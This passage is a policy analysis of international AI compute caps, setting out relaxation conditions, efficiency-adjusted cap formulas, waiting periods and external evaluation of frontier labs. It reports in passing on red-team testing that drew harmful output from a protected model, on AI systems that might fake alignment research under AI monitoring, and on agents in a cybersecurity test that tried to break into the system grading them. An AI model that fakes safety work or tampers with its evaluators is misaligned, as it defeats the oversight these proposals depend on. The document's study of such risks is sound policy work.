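The signatories could leave the judgement to a council of experts, which might forecast the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Presumably the agreement should end once it no longer makes much difference to that chance. Finke writes that it should end if it substantially lowers the chance, but this must be a slip, since that is when the agreement would be doing the most good. A government could still reject the forecast because it cared more about unemployment than the council did, or because it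 was more or less cautious. Governments that foresaw such a conflict would be less likely to sign.

A narrower question, such as whether AI systems come with mathematical proofs of safety, would leave less to the council's discretion. Finke describes a research agenda by Tegmark and Omohundro in which researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and then prove that those algorithms meet stated requirements. The limit might rise once this worked for systems that could deliver a significant share of AI's economic benefits. An outsider could check such a proof without trusting the developer, though someone would still have to choose the right requirements. Many AI developers treat the approach as intractable.

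Finke's more practical examples come from current research. One is timed adversarial testing, in which testers with an incentive to succeed try to make a model produce harmful output. In the study Finke describes, testers together spent 3,000 hours on a protected system. None obtained harmful output in all ten test cases, though they did in many individual cases. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

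A treaty could require a model above a set level of ability to produce no harmful output in a test like this. The contrast between the two results shows how much depends on the details, so drafters would have to specify the number of hours, the choice of testers, their rewards and the number of failures allowed. They would also need a rule about refusals, because a system that refused almost every request could pass without being much use. Even 3,000 hours of testing is less than the use a model gets after public release. The test also covers only misuse by people, so it would provide little evidence about whether the model might act against its users on its own.

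To address that second danger, Finke turns to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers try to break a model's computation into features, distinct concepts that people can recognise. A relaxation condition might require that researchers be able to explain a capable model's outputs with an exhaustive set of features. Inspectors would need to confirm that no important feature was missing, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

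In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how a research team chose more modest goals and turned to tasks that stand in for important safety problems and can be tested on today's models. A treaty could specify such tasks much more easily than a complete explanation of how a model works, although success at them would prove less.

Social preparedness would need its own evidence. Finke suggests that each signatory could submit a plan, in a set format, for handling advanced AI. Anyone could check that the plans had arrived, but not that they would work. A state that wanted to keep the limit could also withhold its plan. Climate reporting under the Paris Agreement is not encouraging, since 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their latest reports by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

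Finke doesn't recommend any of these conditions in particular and considers none of them sufficient alone.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke proposes postponing the choice. The compute cap would apply from the start, for a five-year term. During that time the signatories would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

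Finke's model is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members first committed themselves to research and worked out binding restrictions later. Finke would impose the restrictions first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The delay would have some value, because the organisation could observe how the cap affected safety research before writing those conditions.

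The new organisation would need the signatories to approve its conditions. Finke wants this because some governments will fear AI more than others, and a body acting alone might write conditions that are too strict or too lax. But an extension would need agreement too, so a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and wait for the term to run out. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough. That would stop a small country from blocking the conditions, but it wouldn't help if the United States or China refused, since an agreement without either of them would be worth little.

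### A halt with no end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the opposite choice. Their paper sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which has unlimited duration. If the parties disagree, the halt continues. They want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest that the conditions for lifting it may include:

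- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and an outsider would struggle to verify whether the conditions, as written, had been met. People could reasonably disagree about whose consensus counts and how much caution is needed.

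A deeper problem with requiring a track record is that researchers could build one only on weaker models. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very capable models, at a stage where humanity could not recover from a failure, and the halt would prevent researchers from training such models. Even after a long record of success, someone would still have to judge whether the same methods would work on them. An absence of incidents is weaker evidence for the same reason, though years of research designed to address this problem should count for more than years without an accident.

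The draft allows smaller changes in the meantime. A technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the compute thresholds needed to change, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years. The United States and China could each veto a higher threshold. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without their approval. This emergency power would mostly be used to tighten the limit, so relaxing it would be slower by design.

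Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and leaders could later decide that a shorter halt was enough.

### How long the parties can wait

A long halt is safer only if it holds. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and its supporters think a much longer delay would be dangerous. An Astral Codex Ten post argues that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university's computers were enough to train a dangerous model, and then neither side could check on the other. The post concludes that the parties should get what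 they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

Plan A therefore includes, from the start, a way to relax its limits. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work on alignment. They go further once they are very certain that the systems are aligned.

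This condition depends on research into whether AI is safe, and AI systems would produce much of that research. Astral Codex Ten recognises that they might fake it. In Plan A, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor their work and refer anything suspicious to people. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems of this kind would be either aligned or controllable enough to rely on.

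Even a wait of five years may be too long for rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable, but their computing capacity continues to double every six months. If the follower broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it broke the agreement two years later, with many more chips, it would need 5.74 months. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to respond, so both countries must pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

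In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring to both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain the agreement until month 31.8, only just over half of Finke's five-year term. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not sustain the agreement at all. Plan A's pause would also last five years, so it too would have to remain worth the cost of monitoring for that long.

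Gan's inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and estimates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. One likely reason for the difference is that Gan's follower can race at full speed, whereas the cheat in Plan A has only the chips that inspectors missed. A limit on the total number of chips would also slow Gan's follower. Finke's proposal caps only the compute of training runs, so it would need a further restriction to have the same effect.

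An unchanged cap also becomes looser as training methods improve, and this may happen before the new organisation has finished drafting its first relaxation condition. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after five years developers could stay under the cap and train models that would have needed 243 times as much compute when the agreement began.

### Capabilities that nobody should develop

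Some people want certain kinds of AI to remain off limits permanently, which would make a relaxation condition unnecessary. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as a proponent of this view. But in "The choice before us", the closing chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for a halt before artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while leaving open the option of going further, given strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue.

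A similar public statement from the Future of Life Institute, which had 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Both proposals contain conditions for relaxation, though very demanding ones. Unusually, opinion polls could provide some of the evidence for public support, but the statement does not specify which countries' publics would count or how large a majority they would need.

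A permanent ban makes more sense if it applies directly to a dangerous ability. Finke's examples are AI that can replicate itself, do a large share of today's intellectual work or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, all without human help. Unlike a compute cap, a ban on these abilities would not go out of date. But nobody has yet defined the abilities well enough to keep companies from getting around the definitions, and governments may disagree about which ones are too valuable to give up. Finke therefore considers it more promising to combine limits that are easier to verify with conditions for relaxing them.

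## Setting how far and how fast the limit moves

An adjustment clause needs to specify what happens to the limit after a trigger occurs. It can move the limit in a single step to a figure the parties agreed in advance. It can also recalculate the limit with a formula based on a published number, such as an estimate of how fast training methods are improving. Or it can leave the limit unchanged and impose a waiting period, which controls how soon one model can help to build the next.

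A single step is the easiest rule to check, because everyone knows the new figure beforehand. The pause rule of Scholefield and colleagues is an extreme case, a step to zero. Between steps, however, more efficient training methods weaken the cap. If the cap changed only at the three-yearly review conferences that Scher and colleagues propose, and training methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, a run at the cap could by the next conference achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the previous one. Negotiators could allow for this with a larger first step, but the cap would then start out stricter than necessary. Developers would also have a reason to begin their largest runs just before the step.

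### The proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* collects the figures from the four proposals that specify them.

| Proposal | Cap on one training run (FLOP) | Runs that need monitoring or a licence (FLOP) | Cap on computing speed (FLOP per second) | Speed that needs monitoring or a licence (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) | None | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (monitoring) |
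| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ (licence) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ (licence) |

The Miotti proposal here is a different text from the draft by Miotti and Wasil with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP.

For models that existed before the agreement, Scher and colleagues add a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many of these models are public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but the limit would prevent large modifications.

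A cap also needs a date attached. MIRI chose 10²⁴ assuming the agreement would take effect one to two years later. At a threefold improvement each year, a model trained at the cap would by then match one trained with three to nine times as much compute when MIRI chose the figure. An adjustment clause should therefore count from the day the drafters chose the number, even if the parties sign much later.

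### Who can change the thresholds in the Scher draft

The United States and China are the initial members of an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body operates under the Council and is led by a Director-General. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

Article IV lets the technical body modify the limits on training and post-training by the process in Article III, in which it proposes changes through the Director-General and any Council member can veto them. The draft is not quite clear about whether a change takes effect if the Council does not respond. Under Article III the changes are proposals, which suggests that someone must approve them. But under Article XIV the technical body "may change" definitions subject to the veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects.

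The Director-General can make emergency changes for 30 days to the training thresholds, the 16-chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could impose the same change again if the Council refused to approve it.

Changes to the main text are amendments. The Council sends every party the proposed amendment, the reasons for it and its expected effects, but the amendment needs only the Council's consensus to take effect. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

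If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. It can exempt activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the Council vetoes the exemption.

None of these provisions specifies how far a threshold should move. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But this requirement also makes the thresholds hard to tighten. If training methods improve despite the draft's ban on such research, either country can veto a lower cap and keep it at 10²⁴. With an automatic formula, the cap would fall unless both countries agreed to stop it.

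### A formula for the cap

The formula depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods that use it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates its growth at the frontier by multiplying three annual growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. A compute cap stops cheaper hardware and larger investment from making a training run bigger, but algorithms can still improve.

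Let *C*₀ be the cap at the start, *g* the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, and *t* the number of years since the start. A run of *C*(*t*) FLOP in year *t* achieves as much as *C*(*t*) × *g*ᵗ FLOP would have achieved at the start. To hold effective compute at its original level, the parties need

*C*(*t*) × *g*ᵗ = *C*₀, and so *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

For example, if *C*₀ = 10²⁴ and *g* = 3, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three. It reaches the monitoring line of 10²² after about 4.2 years, when 3ᵗ = 100.

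By then there would be no gap between the monitoring line and the cap, so the formula would eliminate the monitored runs, whose test results could best show what *g* was. The parties could lower the line along with the cap, but after three years the line would be at 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day. MIRI set the line at 10²² partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

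The post-training limit would have to move too. If it stayed at 10²³ FLOP, the cap on new models would fall below it after about 2.1 years. A developer could then legally spend more compute modifying an old model, possibly a much stronger one, than training a new one.

The cap in this example falls by about 9% a month, so the clause must also specify which month's cap applies to a run that takes several months. The simplest choice is the cap in force when the run starts. The clause would then need to limit the length of each run, because otherwise developers could start early and keep training under the old cap.

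### Choosing a value for *g*

The newest review of the estimates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), gives a figure of 3.22 times a year. This is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and excludes savings from cheaper hardware. The figure measures the cost of using models, but the review finds it close to the pre-training rate of about 2.7 times a year. In pre-training, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

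With *g* = 3.22, the cap would be 3.0 × 10²² FLOP after three years and would reach the monitoring line after 3.9 years. These figures are close to the illustration, but the 90% confidence interval for *g* runs from 1.54 to 6.75. The cap would reach the line after 10.7 years at the low end and 2.4 years at the high end.

Other estimates are even further apart. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year. The paper calls this method quite unreliable.

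MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, a 60-fold improvement each year. For each level of ability on a public index, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes using subjective weights. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only a 1.6-fold improvement each year, with the data and model size held fixed.

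| Source of the estimate | *g* | Cap after three years, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until the cap reaches 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9.8 years |
| Illustration | 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22 | 3.0 × 10²² | 3.9 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 | 10²¹ | 2 years |
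| MIRI | 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, whereas Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. A clause meant to hold ability constant should count gains from data, since developers will use whatever data they have. MIRI's figure measures how fast cheaper models catch up with an ability that others have already reached, which is close to what treaty drafters need to know. But some of that catching up probably comes from distillation, and a halt would stop the supply of new, stronger models to distill from. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

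A constant *g* may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in ten years (a factor of about 1.35 a year), compared with 22,000-fold (about 2.7 a year) in an earlier estimate that ignored scale. A falling cap pushes developers towards smaller runs, so the formula might tighten the cap more than necessary over time. However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below any cap in these proposals.

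The same paper finds that progress has come in jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains, measured logarithmically. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A formula based on an average would not reflect such a jump until someone published a new estimate.

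Progress may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the near-doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress. This suggests that an average of the past decade may be a poor guide to *g*, though it is not itself an estimate of *g*. If efficiency improved twice as fast as before, a *g* of 3 would become 9, and the cap would meet the monitoring line after 2.1 years. A successful ban on research would lower *g*. The parties would have to measure *g* again during the agreement, and decide beforehand who does so and by what method.

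### Why the chip limit must move with the cap

The Scher draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A web version of the treaty, on the site for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts their combined speed at 15,840 TFLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Training runs reach only part of that peak. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes cheating with them impractical. After three years of the formula with *g* = 3, the cap would fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the same chips would reach it in about 68 days.

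Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater could train faster by using less precise arithmetic at 50% utilisation. On that assumption, the times are two years and 27 days.

The registration limit, the number of chips above which an owner must declare them, therefore has to fall with the cap. To keep the original five years, it would have to fall at the same rate, reaching a single H100 after about 2.5 years. If the parties accepted one year instead of five, the limit in year three would be about three chips. Scher and colleagues expect the limit might have to come down to eight, but they note that smaller clusters are much harder to find.

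Cheating would also become cheaper. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. If hardware kept providing 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the historical rate given in *From AGI to ASI*, a run just over the cap would cost about $11,000 after three years.

The proposals with higher caps have more room, but they permit much stronger models from the start. Hardware just below Miotti's licensing speed would need 317 years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and hardware just below Aguirre's would need 32 years. After three years of the same formula, these times would fall to about 12 years and 14 months, respectively.

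### A limit on perplexity

A limit on perplexity could remove the need to estimate *g*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026. A better training method would bring a developer closer to such a limit, just as extra compute would.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as log-perplexity, the loss *L* from which perplexity is calculated. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would commit to staying above a common limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, so the limit would move in a single step. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no starting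 value or date.

OpenAI's test data come from its own internal code. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 on the same data, so the companies can be compared, but only because OpenAI gave Microsoft access.

Perplexity can miss large capability gains. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. Under a perplexity limit, they would have counted as nearly the same model.

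### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits the speed of progress but not the size of each training run. Amodei's version would last 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended it. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and wants people to have time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work, and the company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

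Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop a new model with the help of the previous one, and cannot begin until the wait is over. A 90-day wait makes each cycle 270 days long and slows the company by a third, while a 14-day wait slows it by only 7%. If AI cut the work to 30 days, the 90-day wait would slow the company by three quarters and the 14-day wait by about a third. However fast the work became, the company could complete no more than about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day one. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of *g*.

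The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. With a 90-day wait, the first model could not have helped with capabilities research until October, about when the third finished training. A 14-day wait would have made much less difference.

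A waiting period does not limit how much better each new model is, so a company might train fewer, larger ones. The law would also have to say when the wait begins and how much additional training makes an old model count as a new one. Otherwise a company could keep improving a model whose wait had already ended. A company could also exploit the exemption for safety work, since much research improves both safety and capabilities.

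The power to extend the wait has critics. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei did not say how to keep its officials in check. An agency that could extend the wait without limit could in effect ban a model indefinitely. A cap on the total wait would prevent that, but the agency might then have to allow the release of a model it still considered dangerous.

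### One-way and two-way adjustment

Any estimate of *g* will be somewhat wrong, and the error compounds. If a clause used 3 when the true figure was 1.6, the cap after three years would be 6.6 times stricter than intended. If the true figure was 10, the cap would be 37 times too loose.

In a one-way clause, the cap can only fall, so nobody can raise it by disputing the estimate. But the parties also can't correct a cap that has fallen too far. In a two-way clause, they could recalculate the cap each year from *C*₀ and the latest estimate of the total gain in efficiency since the start. If an earlier estimate had been too high, the cap might then rise, but this would only restore the effective limit the parties had agreed. Raising the cap because AI had become safer is a separate decision, with its own relaxation conditions.

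A party that wanted more compute would have reason to argue for low estimates. One compromise would let cuts take effect immediately but delay upward corrections until a second, independent estimate confirmed them.

Both kinds of clause need a floor, the lowest figure the cap can reach without a new decision. In the Scher draft, 10²² FLOP is an obvious choice because the cap meets the monitoring line there. But once the cap stopped falling, the models it allowed would become more capable again. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become infeasible if methods improved so far that one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. The clause should require the parties to meet and consider other controls when the cap reaches the floor.

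*C*₀ is the obvious ceiling for corrections, because no corrected estimate of *g* can justify a higher cap unless training methods have become worse since the start. The parties could also restrict how far the cap moves in one year, for example by dividing it by at least two and at most six, the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That would limit the damage from one bad estimate, but the cap would move too slowly to keep up with another advance as large as the transformer, so the parties would still need an emergency power like the Director-General's.

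## Checking from outside whether a capability trigger has been met

A capability trigger works only if someone outside the company can measure a model's ability well enough for the other parties to act on the result. Once the parties have chosen which ability to measure, they fix the test and the pass mark, get access to the right model, draw out its full ability, score the results, report the uncertainty, and let a second team repeat the work.

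### Running the test

The parties should settle the test, the pass mark and the treatment of borderline results before the model exists. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments, shows how much the wording matters. One of its thresholds concerns AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must see its models improving, or expect them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause. The words "expect" and "plausible" give the company a lot of discretion. A treaty would need to specify the measure, the baseline period and the degree of confidence required.

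Tests also stop registering increases in ability once models do well enough on them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate in this way by August. Drafters therefore need harder tasks in reserve and a way to put old and new scores on one scale.

Evaluators should test the company's most capable model, whether or not the public can use it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already each let an outside evaluator, METR, use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Evaluators still need some assurance that the company isn't holding back a stronger model. The company could give them a list of all its training runs to compare with records of its computing.

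Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. A model's score depends on the instructions, software tools and amount of computation that evaluators give it for each task. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. If that is even roughly right, a test limited to an ordinary user's compute would miss much of what the model can do for its developer.

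Scoring should happen on machines that the model cannot reach. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents also tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

The evaluators then report a range as well as a score. The range should cover their analysis choices, because these can matter more than chance variation between tasks. Finally, a second team should test the same version of the model with its own tasks and its own elicitation. If it reuses everything from the first team, it will mostly repeat the first team's mistakes.

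### Embedded evaluators

A visiting tester sees only what the company chooses to show. Amodei's September essay proposes that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies.

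CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the highest. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

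OpenAI has promised a similar approach. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot that the company had already run in the summer, before Amodei's essay, on much tighter terms. The table compares the pilot with METR's two arrangements at Anthropic: the embedded team and a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

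| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | What the company could remove before publication | Could evaluators disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August | One from METR and one from Redwood Research, accompanied on site | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| Anthropic research study, 12 August to 29 October | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes |
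| Anthropic embedded team, from 15 October | Six METR employees | Laptops, office and internal tools | Limited categories, including customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture | Yes, and they can say whether they agree |

The embedded METR team has the best terms, but critics doubt that those terms are enough. Zvi Mowshowitz has complained that companies withhold some of the access they promised. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects the METR team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

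Krell's employer may benefit from more auditing, but the research study gives the point some support. METR needed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for eleven weeks to answer a few related questions about one company. If a treaty required a similar answer every quarter, that work alone would take about a third of a six-person team's time.

Evaluators also depend on the goodwill of the company they assess. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a finding could still end a voluntary arrangement. Amodei's November outline would require embedded evaluators by law, which would largely solve that problem within one country.

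Companies have reason to be careful about giving evaluators access, since they fear that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. In August METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### METR's November finding

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

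METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

METR then ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged from interviews, surveys and internal data that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain the 80% figure is. Staff mostly use AI as an assistant and do not yet leave whole research projects to it. In informal polls, they said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster,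 but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

The 1.9 figure depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In its overall judgement, METR allows for more error than the confidence interval does and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

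The index may also overstate progress on messier work, because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But METR has seen signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. If so, publishing evidence that a trigger has been met could increase the danger the trigger is meant to limit.

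A public body could examine the evidence in confidence instead. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full, roughly 100-page report. A second team could then check the report, though Congress would need technical staff to do this.

### Whether the pace of progress could be a trigger

Suppose an agreement tightened a limit when progress reached twice its earlier rate. Whether METR's result met the trigger would depend on how the parties treated uncertainty. If they used the central estimate of 1.9, the result would narrowly miss the trigger. If they needed only the confidence interval to include 2, the result would meet it. If they required 95% confidence that the true figure exceeded 2, the result would fall well short. The central estimate would then have to reach about 2.6, assuming intervals of similar width and errors that are symmetrical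 in percentage terms.

Anthropic has already had this difficulty with its own threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the report was less firm, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

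In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version, thinks the company has already met it. A developer facing a tighter limit would have more reason to stay just below a round number than Anthropic did in August.

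The clause must also specify what has to double. Cotra shows how large the difference can be:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain.
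2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the improvement rate rises with the square root of the amount of research work. Researchers would have to get through four to nine times as much.
3. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra guesses that the gain needed today is about tenfold.

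A trigger worded as "AI doubles the output of researchers" would therefore take effect much earlier than "AI doubles the pace of progress". It would also be harder to verify, because verification would rely heavily on staff surveys. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May, it found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

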